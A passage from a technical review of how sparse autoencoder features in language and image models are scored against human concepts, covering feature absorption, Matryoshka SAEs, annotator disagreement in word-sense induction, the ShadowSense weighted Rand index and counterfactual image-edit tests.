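0.05 × (2 − δ) + 0.20 × 1

This falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. Many SAEs keep every feature's direction at length 1, so the specific feature has to be more active to make up for the extra length its direction would otherwise have. The value with full absorption is then 0.27, which is still less than 0.30. Training therefore favours absorption even though the general feature becomes less accurate.

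If the specific property sometimes occurs alone, absorption may be only partial. In a version of the toy model where this happened 5% of the time, the general feature's strength fell from 1.00 to 0.67 when both properties were present. A threshold of zero would not detect the change.

For real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which all of the letter's main features were inactive. They counted such a word as a case of absorption if one other feature pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction and had a much larger effect on the model's answer than any other feature. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words that the probe classified correctly. It is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several features absorb the letter together. The method also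 can't detect absorption after layer 17 of Gemma, because by then the model has copied the information about the letter to a later token.

They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including their own SAEs for small Qwen and Llama models. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. Making an SAE larger can therefore add useful specific features while making its general ones less reliable.

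The same thing can happen with meaning as well as spelling. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words, which was active on "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 features, the closest equivalent skipped Lily and Sue, which had features of their own. Anyone who looked only at that feature's strongest examples could easily have missed the omission.

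### Is there one correct set of features?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough SAE would find the model's true features, as researchers had once hoped. They call a set of units canonical if the set is unique and complete and its units cannot be broken into smaller parts.

They tested completeness by moving features between SAEs of different sizes, which they called stitching. An SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its features, so a feature from another SAE is easy to add. If adding one from a larger SAE reduces the smaller SAE's error, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the sum now includes it twice, so the new feature should replace the smaller SAE's corresponding features.

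Leask and colleagues used eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two from Gemma Scope. Trying every combination would have taken too long, so they used the similarity between feature directions to decide which features were new. In the GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the 768-feature SAE. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". On text where this feature was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher.

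Other features in the larger SAEs each resembled several features from smaller SAEs. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A small SAE might have three features for colours and three for shapes, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can have a feature for each of the nine combinations and represent the blue square with only one. This is sparser, but it leaves no feature for "blue".

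To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first instead of on the model's activations. It represented 49,152 features with 2,304 units, using about four units per feature. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into units for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a feature's units picked the correct feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

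But the other four options were random features, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough to choose correctly. The units also explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions. Absorption might explain the capital E. If the "Einstein" feature has taken over from a general feature for words starting with E, its direction should include that feature's direction, just as the direction for "short" includes "starts with S".

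These results are good evidence that SAEs don't settle on one set of features as they grow, at least for two small models. The results don't rule out a correct set. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether one exists, and they recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task. Kilgarriff similarly thought that the right set of word senses depends on the task.

Trying eight SAE sizes is a reasonable reply to the objection that there is no correct size, but it makes evaluation harder because it gives eight chances of a lucky match with the list. Choosing the size, like choosing the features, therefore requires a separate set of labels. A single setting may also suit some concepts and not others. Chanin and colleagues found this for sparsity. The features for some letters were most accurate with about 30 to 50 features active at once, but the feature for Z was best in the sparsest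 SAEs.

### Learning several levels at once

Matryoshka SAEs, which Klotz and colleagues included in their matching study, try to avoid the choice of size. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 features on Gemma 2 2B. The first 2,048 features have to reconstruct the model's activations on their own, and so do the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and the full set. The main training objective is

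L = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features and the sum runs over the five sizes.

In the toy model of absorption, suppose the general feature is among the first 2,048 and the specific one is not. When both properties are present, the smallest reconstruction always lacks c, which gives a squared error of 1. If the general feature also stops firing, the reconstruction lacks p as well and the error rises to 2. Absorption now increases the error, so training favors keeping the general feature active.

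Bussmann and colleagues compared this SAE with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE of the same size, both with an average of 40 active features.

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Features needed per letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The improvement is large and the loss of accuracy is small, though training also took about 50% longer. In further tests, as the number of features grew from 4,000 to 65,000, Matryoshka SAEs stayed stable or improved on almost all measures, while other designs often got worse.

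On models trained to play chess and Othello, where researchers know which properties of the board the features should match, Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as other designs when few features were active and somewhat worse when many were. Bussmann and colleagues give these tests less weight because the models are so small. But the board-game tests are closer to a test against human concepts than the first-letter task is, so the reduction in absorption may not carry over to every concept list.

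Nothing ensures that the five sizes correspond to levels that people use, such as "bird" and "finch". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nested design doesn't guarantee that the same useful features reappear when researchers repeat the training or change the sparsity.

The separation between levels isn't strict either. In the standard version of the method, errors in the larger reconstructions also affect how the early features develop. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026), which applies the method to data about users' preferences, says that later features can't change earlier ones, but that is true only of a variant that Bussmann and colleagues tried and abandoned. The variant reduced absorption further in the sparser SAEs but made the features worse at detecting concepts.

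### Scoring at different levels

Even with a better SAE, the evaluator has to decide which level of concept to score. Suppose a collection contains 100 photographs of birds with yellow throats, 100 with yellow crowns and 100 with yellow wings, with no overlap. The table shows the average F1 of four imaginary SAEs with different features for yellow.

| Features in the SAE | Key lists the three body parts | Key lists only "yellow" | "Yellow", combining up to three features |
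|---|---|---|---|
| One for anything yellow | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One for each body part | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One for yellow that misses crowns, and one for crowns | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| One for anything yellow, and one for each body part | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Merging concepts in the key, as OntoNotes did with word senses, means using the second column of scores instead of the first. This doubles the score of the SAE with a single yellow feature and halves the score of the one that separates body parts. Merging makes sense if nobody needs the distinction or annotators can't make it, but the merged scores can't show whether the SAE represents the finer concepts.

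Combining features removes the penalty for splitting, so all four SAEs get a perfect score in the last column. It can't help the first SAE with the three body parts, because a single feature can't separate them. Matching procedures that join features with "or" therefore don't penalize splitting, but they still penalize lumping. They also hide absorption in this example, because the missing crowns have a feature of their own.

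A hierarchical concept list would let the evaluator score both levels. The everyday list that Yan and colleagues used groups its concepts into 53 categories, so it could supply labels such as "panda" and "mammal", though an evaluator would still need labelled instances. The two scores should stay separate, because averaging them would rank the SAE with the missing crowns (0.79) above the first two SAEs (0.75 each), even though it is the only one of the three whose general feature is unreliable.

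Another option is partial credit, with a smaller penalty for confusing two similar concepts than for confusing two distant ones. Jurgens and Stevens's measure of similarity between senses could supply the weights, but it depends heavily on how WordNet organises words. Two verb senses often have a similarity of zero because they share no ancestor in WordNet, even if people would consider them related.

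The amount of credit is also arbitrary. When the concept is "yellow throat", counting each yellow crown or wing as half right raises the general yellow feature's F1 from 0.50 to 0.80, and counting each as 90% right raises it to 0.97. Concepts that are close in a hierarchy can also have very different consequences. For example, a safety monitor needs to distinguish a lie told to a user from a lie told by a character in a story.

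Reporting splitting and lumping separately avoids these arbitrary weights. The evaluator can report how many features it takes to cover each concept, how many listed concepts each feature covers, and each feature's recall on each subtype. The SAE with the missing crowns has a yellow feature with 67% recall overall, which doesn't look especially strange. The gap shows in the feature's recall by subtype, which is 100% on throats and wings but 0% on crowns. Users can see from these separate figures what is wrong with each SAE, though the figures don't give a single ranking.

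### Can fine groups be merged later?

Groups in an answer key are clearly easier to join than to take apart, which may make splitting seem the less serious mistake. For example, each OntoNotes group corresponds to a set of WordNet senses, so a program can convert WordNet labels into OntoNotes labels. Converting them the other way requires somebody to read the sentences again.

After a program finds the groups, somebody has to work out which ones belong together. Jurgens and Stevens's two experiments show how much this depends on the supply of labels. One of their algorithms, Clustering by Committee, produces many small groups. Using the words in a five-word window to represent each context, it made more than 200 groups for each invented word, yet it identified the original noun well. The experimenters had 4,000 training contexts with known answers, or at least 16 per group on average, so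 they could easily name each group.

Human annotators had to label the 2010 competition data, and there were far fewer labels. The table shows how often the same algorithm gave the correct sense after the organisers' procedure had learned to map groups to senses.

| Information about the context | Groups per word | Correct after mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 11.4 | 52.4% |
| 25-word window | 32.2 | 45.0% |
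| 5-word window | 39.7 | 39.5% |
| Word order | 54.9 | 30.3% |

The procedure had about 71 labelled uses per word, so the 54.9 groups in the last row had an average of only 1.3 labels each. Pedersen's 50 random groups scored 34.2% under the same kind of mapping, so these groups were no easier to merge than random ones. A different algorithm that made only 1.68 groups per word scored 55.6%, although it hardly separated the uses at all. Moderate splitting did no such harm, since UoY, which scored highest under this mapping, had 11.5 groups per word.

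Features show the same difference. Someone who wants a detector for words starting with L can easily find the separate features for lowercase and capital letters and combine them. Absorption is harder to undo, because each missing word may have its own feature. In the example with 100 cases, adding a feature that recovers one of the ten missed cases raises F1 only from 0.947 to 0.953, well below the 0.03 increase that Chanin and colleagues used to detect splitting. Searching for features with similar directions may not help much either, since the "short" feature had a similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S.

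Lumping, on the other hand, can be easier to undo for features than for groups of word uses. A mixed group of word uses doesn't show how to divide it. Features overlap, so a researcher with one feature for blue and another for squares can find blue squares by requiring both to be active. If no other feature makes the necessary distinction, the researcher has to train a larger SAE or return to the model's own activations.

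Which mistake is worse also depends on what the feature is for. If an engineer uses a feature as an alarm, lumping produces false alarms, which are annoying but easy to notice. Absorption makes the alarm miss the cases that the general feature has stopped covering, and the engineer would need labelled examples of each important subtype to discover this.

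## When human annotators disagree

The scores in the earlier sections treat human labels as correct. But people often label the same instance differently, and an evaluator who uses one person's labels may penalise a feature for matching somebody else's. How the evaluator should handle a disagreement depends on what caused it.

### Error, ambiguity and level of detail

Suppose two people sort uses of the word "club". One misreads a sentence and puts a cricket club with the weapons, which is an error. They also disagree about "She bought a golf club", but neither is wrong, because the sentence is ambiguous and she could have bought a stick or a business. Finally, one person puts sports clubs and nightclubs together, while the other separates them. Here they understood every sentence the same way and differ only in how finely they divide the word's meanings.

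An evaluator should correct errors, accept either label for an ambiguous instance, and, where annotators differ in level of detail, choose one level or score several. To find the cause of a disagreement, the evaluator can first ask annotators to recheck their labels, since they can often spot their own errors on a second look. A difference in detail shows in the contingency table of one annotator's groups against the other's. If every finer group fits inside one coarser group, the finer grouping has perfect homogeneity when scored against the coarser one, and only its completeness is reduced. Disagreements that remain after both checks are more likely to come from ambiguous sentences.

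Annotators disagree for other reasons in other kinds of labelling. Rizzi, Rosso and Fersini, writing about hateful content in the *Proceedings of CoMeDi* (2025), cite a taxonomy that attributes disagreement to sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Subjectivity could matter a lot for a concept like "deception" or "manipulation", though it matters little for "club".

Coarser labels don't remove every disagreement. OntoNotes revised its groups of senses until annotators agreed on 90% of a sample, but for a few common verbs, such as "leave", agreement never reached that target, even after repeated revisions.

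### Rating how well each sense fits

Asking annotators for the single best sense hides ambiguity. *Investigations on Word Senses and Word Usages* (Erk, McCarthy and Gaylord, 2009) instead had three people rate every WordNet sense of a word, from 1 (completely different from the use in the sentence) to 5 (identical). The study covered 430 sentences and 11 words. In one sentence, a question "provoked arguments in America" about an anthology of women's literature. All three annotators gave the "controversy" and "debate" senses of "argument" a 4 or 5, but they rated the "line of reasoning" sense 3, 4 and 1.

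On average, an annotator gave at least two senses a rating of 3 or more in 79% of the sentences, and gave at least two senses the top rating in 28%. About half of the sentences came from SemCor, whose annotators had given the target word only one sense in each of those sentences.

Erk and colleagues tested whether near-duplicate senses in WordNet, which a coarser dictionary would merge, could explain the ratings. They treated two senses as mergeable if their ratings had a significant positive correlation across sentences. Depending on the annotator, between 43% and 72% of sentences still had two senses that were rated 3 or higher and weren't mergeable. They conclude that coarser senses can't explain the ratings. The test makes that conclusion rather easy to reach, because most of the words had only 50 sentences, so a correlation below about 0.28 would not have been significant. If we count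 only ratings of 5, the range falls to between 5% and 8%.

The organisers of the 2013 WSI competition, who used these sentences as trial data, gave the harsher explanation that the annotators had often accepted senses that didn't apply. They reported that trained lexicographers had found this when they re-examined the data. In *ShadowSense* (2024), Herman and Jakubíček object that the organisers didn't say how many lexicographers there were or how well they agreed with each other.

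A second experiment by Erk and colleagues is harder to dismiss because it didn't involve a dictionary. Three annotators rated how similar a word's meaning was in two sentences, for 1,530 pairs of sentences. They again used the whole scale, and one pair of sentences containing "charge" got ratings of 2, 3 and 4. The average correlation between two annotators was 0.55, compared with 0.50 in the first experiment. The ratings also correlated, at 0.49 on average, with the overlap between substitutes that other people had proposed for the word in each sentence. This correlation would be unlikely if the intermediate ratings were mostly mistakes. People seem to perceive degrees of similarity, although the share of uses with several good senses depends heavily on the instructions.

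Some of the overlap also comes from how the dictionary divides its entries. *What Do Graded Decisions Tell Us about Verb Uses* examined verb uses that fit several entries in a dictionary of usage patterns. Some did so because of regular shifts in meaning, and others because the dictionary listed two grammatical variants of one pattern separately.

### Predicting disagreement

If disagreement carries information, a program could try to predict it. *CoMeDi Shared Task* (Schlechtweg, Choppa and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on this problem, with data in seven languages. Annotators had rated how similar a word's meaning was in two sentences, from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (identical). For example, three annotators might give ratings of 2, 3 and 2 to "arm" in a sentence about a woman's arm and another about an arm of the sea. The first task was to predict the median rating, which is 2 in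 this example. The second was to predict the average difference between two annotators, which is 0.67 here because the three differences are 1, 0 and 1.

The best system scored an average of 0.66 across the languages on the first task, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The organisers estimated that a human annotator would score 0.95. But they had already removed every pair of sentences on which two annotators differed by more than one point, and every pair whose median rating wasn't a whole number. Each Chinese pair had exactly two annotators, so a one-point difference gave a median such as 3.5. The two rules therefore removed every Chinese pair on which the annotators disagreed, and the human score for Chinese was 1.0. Before this cleaning, agreement in the datasets ranged from 0.41 to 0.83 on the same kind of scale.

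On the second task, the best system's predictions had an average rank correlation of only 0.23 with the real disagreement. For English, no system got above 0.08. The scores were low partly because the target, the average difference between ratings, can reach 3 with two annotators but only 2 with three, and the participants didn't know how many people had rated each pair.

The small number of annotators also makes the target noisy. Suppose two annotators label each pair, with a 10% chance of differing by one point on half of the pairs and a 40% chance on the other half. A system that knew exactly which pairs were difficult would get a correlation of only 0.35. The organisers didn't estimate a human or theoretical limit for this task, so 0.23 may be less poor than it looks. But it is still too low for an evaluator to use a system instead of extra annotators to find doubtful labels.

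### ShadowSense

ShadowSense is a WSI test set built around disagreement. Herman and Jakubíček gave the annotators no list of senses, so each annotator created whatever groups seemed right. Ten people, six of them native speakers, worked on 24 English words, and five native speakers worked on 25 Czech words.

Annotators sorted collocations, such as "football club", instead of sentences. Each collocation stood for all the sentences that contained it, so 3,352 English collocations covered about 1.57 million sentences. This saved a lot of work, but it assumes that each collocation has one meaning, and "golf club" can mean either the organization or the stick. Annotators could skip mixed or uncertain cases. Native English speakers skipped between 0% and 6% of the collocations, and the others between 5% and 49%. Herman and Jakubíček suggest that the native speakers, whom they had hired by the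 hour for this project, may have wanted their work to look complete. If so, they guessed at some of the labels instead of skipping those collocations.

The English annotators made 8.11 groups per word on average, and the Czech annotators 3.6. Because each person had different groups, Herman and Jakubíček compared people with the unadjusted Rand index, the proportion of pairs that two annotators both group together or both keep apart. They report a mean of 0.817 for all ten English annotators, 0.822 for the native English speakers, and 0.914 for Czech. They appear to have swapped the two English figures, because averaging the scores in their table gives the reverse. Either way, the native speakers agreed with each other about as much as the full English group did.

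An agreement of 0.817 sounds high, but two people who both make many groups will keep most pairs apart even if they sort at random. If each makes k groups of equal size, independently of the other, they treat a pair alike with probability

(1/k)² + (1 − 1/k)²

The first term is the chance that both annotators put the pair together, and the second is the chance that both keep it apart. Their sum is 0.78 for 8.11 groups and 0.60 for 3.6 groups. The English annotators' agreement was therefore only about 15% of the way from chance to perfect, and the Czech annotators' was about 79%.

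The English result depends heavily on the assumption that the groups are equal in size. If one group contained 40% of the collocations and the others shared the rest equally, chance agreement would fall to 0.67, and the English annotators would be about 45% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The same change leaves the Czech result at about 80%. Agreement in Czech was clearly good, while agreement in English could be anywhere from slight to moderate. The adjusted Rand index, which corrects for chance, would have resolved this uncertainty.

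### Weighting pairs by agreement

Herman and Jakubíček don't try to combine the annotators' groups into one answer key. For each pair of instances, they calculate r, the share of annotators who put the two in the same group, leaving out anyone who skipped either instance. They ignore a pair if fewer than half of the annotators labelled both. The weight of a pair is

w = 2|0.5 − r|

so a pair counts fully if everyone agrees and not at all if the annotators split evenly. If r is above 0.5, the right answer is "together", and if it is below 0.5, the right answer is "apart". Let TP be the total weight of the pairs that the program correctly puts together and TN the total for those it correctly keeps apart. FP is the total for pairs it wrongly puts together, and FN for those it wrongly keeps apart. The weighted shadow Rand index is then

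wsRI = 2(TP·TN − FP·FN) / [(TN + FN)(TP + FP) + (TN + FP)(TP + FN)]

Suppose ten annotators sort four collocations: "football club", "cricket club", "dance club" and "wooden club". Five put "football club" and "cricket club" together and give each of the other two its own group. Four put all the clubs that people can go to in one group and leave "wooden club" by itself. The last annotator puts each collocation in its own group.

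| Pair | r | Weight | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football and cricket | 0.9 | 0.8 | Together |
| Football and dance | 0.4 | 0.2 | Apart |
| Cricket and dance | 0.4 | 0.2 | Apart |
| Wooden and any other (three pairs) | 0 | 1 each | Apart |

A program that merges dance clubs with sports clubs has TP = 0.8, TN = 3, FP = 0.4 and FN = 0, so its score is 4.8/6.32 = 0.76. The next table compares this program with two others, and its middle column uses the most common human grouping as the only answer key.

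| Program's groups | Adjusted Rand index, one key | Weighted shadow Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| Football and cricket; dance; wooden | 1 | 1 |
| Football, cricket and dance; wooden | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Football and cricket; dance and wooden | 0.57 | 0.55 |

With a single key, the program that groups nightclubs with weapons scores higher than the one that groups them with sports clubs, even though four annotators grouped nightclubs with sports clubs and none grouped them with weapons. The weighted index reverses the ranking. Herman and Jakubíček also offer a simpler version that drops every pair with r between 0.25 and 0.75 and counts the rest equally. This version gives a perfect score to the program that groups nightclubs with sports clubs.

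The printed formula differs slightly from a weighted adjusted Rand index in its denominator. The standard denominator is larger by (FP − FN)², so the two versions agree only when the program's wrong merges and wrong splits have equal weight. The standard denominator would lower the second program's score from 0.76 to 0.74 and the third's from 0.55 to 0.48. Both versions give 0 to the one-cluster and singleton baselines. Anyone who compares these scores with ordinary adjusted Rand indices should check which denominator the released scoring program uses.

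A more serious weakness is that the weights treat r = 0.5 as the point of greatest uncertainty. If annotators guess among eight equal groups, they put a given pair together about 12% of the time. The pair then gets a weight of about 0.75 as evidence for "apart", even though the annotators were guessing. Comparing r with the value expected by chance, given each annotator's group sizes, could fix this.

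Herman and Jakubíček tested three WSI programs on ShadowSense and on the 2013 competition data.

| | 2013: fuzzy mutual information | 2013: fuzzy B-cubed | ShadowSense: weighted index |
|---|---|---|---|
| BertWSI | 0.209 | 0.641 | 0.761 |
| SymPatternWSI | 0.115 | 0.572 | −0.004 |
| AdaGram | 0.065 | 0.455 | 0.282 |

SymPatternWSI came second on the older data, but on ShadowSense it put nearly all uses of most words in one group. Its fuzzy B-cubed score was already below the one-cluster baseline's 0.623, but the new index makes the failure obvious. Herman and Jakubíček suspect its developers tuned it to the older test.

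BertWSI did well, but we can't tell how close it came to human performance. Herman later wrote, citing ShadowSense, that people's groupings are often comparable in quality to those of WSI programs, but the ShadowSense paper reports no weighted index for individual annotators. Scoring each annotator against the other nine would make the comparison possible.

Sketch Engine's *CoNLL-2025 Shared Task* (2025) announced a larger competition with the weighted index as its official score. The competition has about 25 words per language, each with more than 1,500 sentences. LINGUIST List's *Call for participation* (2025) lists the languages as English, Czech, German, Spanish, Estonian and Chinese. Herman, Jakubíček and colleagues (2025) scheduled the test phase to end on 25 April 2025, but the competition's page lists no results.

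### Using doubtful labels to score features

The same weights work for a single feature and concept. Here r is the share of annotators who say the concept is present in an instance. Suppose three people label photographs for "yellow throat". All three say yes to 60 photographs, and two of the three say yes to another 40. A feature is active only on the first 60. Under majority vote, the feature misses 40 cases and has an F1 of 0.75. With weights, each of the 40 counts a third as much, and F1 rises to 0.90.

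The higher score is fairer if the 40 throats are a colour between yellow and orange, but misleading if the third annotator was careless, because the feature would then get credit for missing clear cases. Weighting may also suit an engineer who wants an alarm for deception less well, because the contested cases, such as statements that are true but misleading, may be the most important ones. Reporting the weighted score next to the ordinary one would show how much the result depends on doubtful labels.

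### How far people agree about features

People also have to judge what a feature means, and recent papers report how well they agree. Raw agreement is a poor guide when one answer is much more common than the other, so most of these papers also report Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement depends on how often each person gives each answer.

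*Many Are My Names* (2026) tested steering, which means strengthening a feature while the model writes and looking for a change in the text. Two people judged whether 191 texts showed the expected effect. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two people judged how plausible the interpretations of 40 features were overall, and how the meaning of the inputs that activate each feature relates to its effect on the output. *RouterInterp* (2026) explains how a model assigns tokens to its specialised parts. This mechanism isn't an SAE, but it raises the same problem. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), a language model and three psychologists decided which of 723 candidate features were valid.

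The chance figures in the table follow from the published agreement and kappa, except in the last row, where both the chance figure and kappa come from the published counts.

| | Judgment | Raw agreement | Chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Many Are My Names* | Does the text show the effect? | 93% | 53% | 0.85 |
| *From Input to Output* | Is the interpretation plausible? | 92.5% | 57% | 0.83 |
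| *From Input to Output* | Are input and output meaning equivalent, shifted or unrelated? | 70% | 29% | 0.58 |
| *RouterInterp* | Yes-or-no label for scoring an explanation | 81% | 62% | 0.49 |
| *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* | Is the feature valid? (model against psychologists) | 70% | 56% | 0.31 |

Annotators agree closely when the question is simple and less when they have to make finer distinctions, as is also true for word senses. But the samples are small. In *From Input to Output*, a kappa of 0.83 means the two annotators disagreed about three features out of 40. The annotators in *Many Are My Names* also saw a language model's note describing the effect before they judged each text, which probably made their judgments more alike.

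The last row shows how a summary can make a language-model judge look more reliable than it is. The model accepted 103 (75%) of the 138 features that the psychologists accepted. But it accepted 286 features in total, so the psychologists rejected 64% of its choices. The paper's final procedure sensibly has a psychologist check the model's labels.

Annotators can also agree on most predictions while the scores based on those predictions correlate less strongly. In *C²R* (2026), people and GPT-5-mini predicted whether a feature would be active on a text. Their predictions matched 97.3% of the time, but the resulting feature scores had a correlation of 0.74. This can happen when nearly every feature gets a similar score, because a few mismatched predictions can then change the ranking a lot.

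Most of these studies ask people to assess a description that a model has already written. This resembles labelling words with somebody else's dictionary, and people might agree less if they had to describe the features themselves. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) avoids descriptions by using an intruder test, in which a person sees several examples that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the one that doesn't. Across 40 features, two people's accuracy correlated at 0.87. Claude's accuracy correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's.

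In a larger comparison from the same paper, the four strongest language models correlated with each other at 0.85 to 0.91 and with human results at 0.77 to 0.84. The models may share tendencies that people don't have. But the human scores came from only 10 to 20 trials per feature, compared with 100 for the models, and noisier scores would lower the correlation anyway. Until somebody separates these explanations, agreement between two language models is weaker evidence than agreement between two people.

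A researcher can test whether a model is good enough to replace an annotator by checking whether it matches the remaining annotators about as well as that person does. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) ran this test with three graduate students and 100 features, and the model passed for all three students. The test gives the model an allowance of 0.15 because people's time is expensive, so the result supports using the model to save money but doesn't show that it judges better than the students.

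### Autoencoders as annotators

Two SAEs trained on the same data also resemble two ShadowSense annotators, because each produces its own categories from the same material, without a shared list. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) measured how well such SAEs agree when they differ only in the random seed that sets their starting weights.

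For each pair of SAEs, an algorithm gave every feature a unique partner in the other SAE, making the partners as similar as possible overall. It ran once on the directions that the SAEs use to detect features and once on those they use to rebuild the activation. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two SAEs for a small Pythia model, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42% of them. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others.

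Many of the unshared features still made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model's explanation of this feature scored 0.865 out of 1, yet the feature's similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Shared features had better explanations on average, but a good explanation doesn't mean that the same feature would appear in another training run.

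Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, investigated whether the unshared features are errors. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, partly because the models and SAEs differed and partly because Gerasimov and colleagues required only one of the two directions to match.

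The unstable features were less important. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often, and this still degraded the reconstruction less than switching off the stable ones. Unstable features also tended to respond to the surface form of the text. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of their explanations, compared with 11% for stable features.

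The individual directions changed from one SAE to the next, but they weren't just noise, because together they covered much the same part of the activation space. In word-sense terms, the SAEs covered much the same range of meaning but divided it into different senses. On an artificial dataset with known features, the SAEs also recovered the right region but not the individual features.

Some disagreement comes from a lack of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features strictly matched those of the larger run after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction and single-feature probing scores hardly changed over the same range, so an evaluator who looked only at them would not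 notice that the features were still changing.

The most useful test for scoring SAEs against human concepts is to repeat the concept matching on SAEs trained with different seeds. If a concept gets an F1 of 0.8 in nine SAEs out of ten, the training method finds it reliably, even if the matching features point in somewhat different directions. If the match appears in only one SAE, it may be luck or one of several possible ways to divide the same region. But agreement between seeds can't show that a feature is correct. The SAEs share a model, a dataset and a training objective, so they could all learn the same feature with the same exceptions, just as annotators with the same faulty instructions can all make the same mistake.

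### When human agreement is a fair ceiling

When two annotators disagree because of errors, a program can do better than the agreement between them, though people often assume it can't. Suppose two people answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the time. A perfect program would agree with each of them 90% of the time.

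The *RouterInterp* result fits this pattern. The language model agreed with people 86% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81%. Under the same assumptions, 81% agreement implies that each person was right about 89% of the time, so a perfect judge would agree with them about 89% of the time. The model is below that limit. The difference between 86% and 81% isn't statistically significant, so it doesn't show that the model was more accurate than the people.

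Combining several annotators also raises the ceiling, because some of their errors cancel out. In Erk and colleagues' second experiment, the average correlation was 0.55 between two annotators and 0.63 between one annotator and the others combined. The higher figure is therefore the appropriate ceiling for features scored against the combined labels.

For rare concepts, raw agreement between annotators gives almost no idea of how high a feature can score. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs show a concept. Each annotator finds 90 of them and wrongly labels 50 others. If their errors are independent, two annotators agree on 98.8% of the photographs. But if we score the second annotator's labels against the first's, as we would a feature, F1 is only 0.58. A perfect feature would get 0.75. An evaluator who saw an F1 of 0.70 and an agreement of 98.8% might conclude that the feature was poor, when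 it had scored nearly as high as a perfect feature would.

Human agreement is a fairer ceiling on a feature's score when the instances are ambiguous. If half of all readers would take "She bought a golf club" to be about a stick, no feature can match a randomly chosen reader more than half the time on that sentence. A single ceiling makes little sense when annotators disagree about how finely to divide senses. A feature for sports clubs might perfectly match annotators who treat them as a separate sense but poorly match those who group them with other clubs, so the evaluator should compare it with each group separately.

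These ceilings limit only how well a feature can match human labels. A model could still draw a sharp, consistent distinction between two uses of a word where people can't agree on whether the uses differ.

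## Checking a match by changing the input or using the feature

Even when annotators agree on every label, a feature can match a concept for the wrong reason. Klotz and colleagues looked at the feature in one of their SAEs that best matched the label "sports ball". The four photographs that activated it most strongly all involved tennis, but one showed no ball and didn't have the label. The feature apparently tracks tennis, and photographs of tennis often include a ball. In a collection where most of the balls are tennis balls, the feature would get a high F1, and more careful labelling wouldn't reveal the mistake.

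An evaluator can catch this by changing the input to test what the feature responds to, for instance by removing the ball from a photograph of a tennis match and checking whether the feature switches off. The evaluator can also test what the feature does, for instance by switching it off inside the model and observing what changes.

### Pairs of images that differ in one attribute

Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images with Flux2, an image-editing model. For birds, they gave it a photograph to edit and a second photograph showing the attribute they wanted. They prompted it to change, say, a solid breast to a spotted one without changing the bird's identity, pose or background. For the everyday scenes in COCO, they only removed objects, because adding them often produces implausible scenes. After discarding failed edits, they had 2,933 pairs of bird images covering 43 attributes and 2,534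 pairs of scene images covering 79 of COCO's 80 kinds of object.

They then took the features that their matching procedure had picked for each attribute on ordinary photographs, and compared the activity of these features before and after the edit. Let A be 1 if at least one of the features matched to an attribute is active on an image, and 0 otherwise. The response to one edit is

δ = A(edited image) − A(original image)

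which is 1 if the features switch on, −1 if they switch off and 0 if nothing changes. Averaging over all pairs gives Δ_add for the attributes that the edits added and Δ_rem for those they removed. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score is

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

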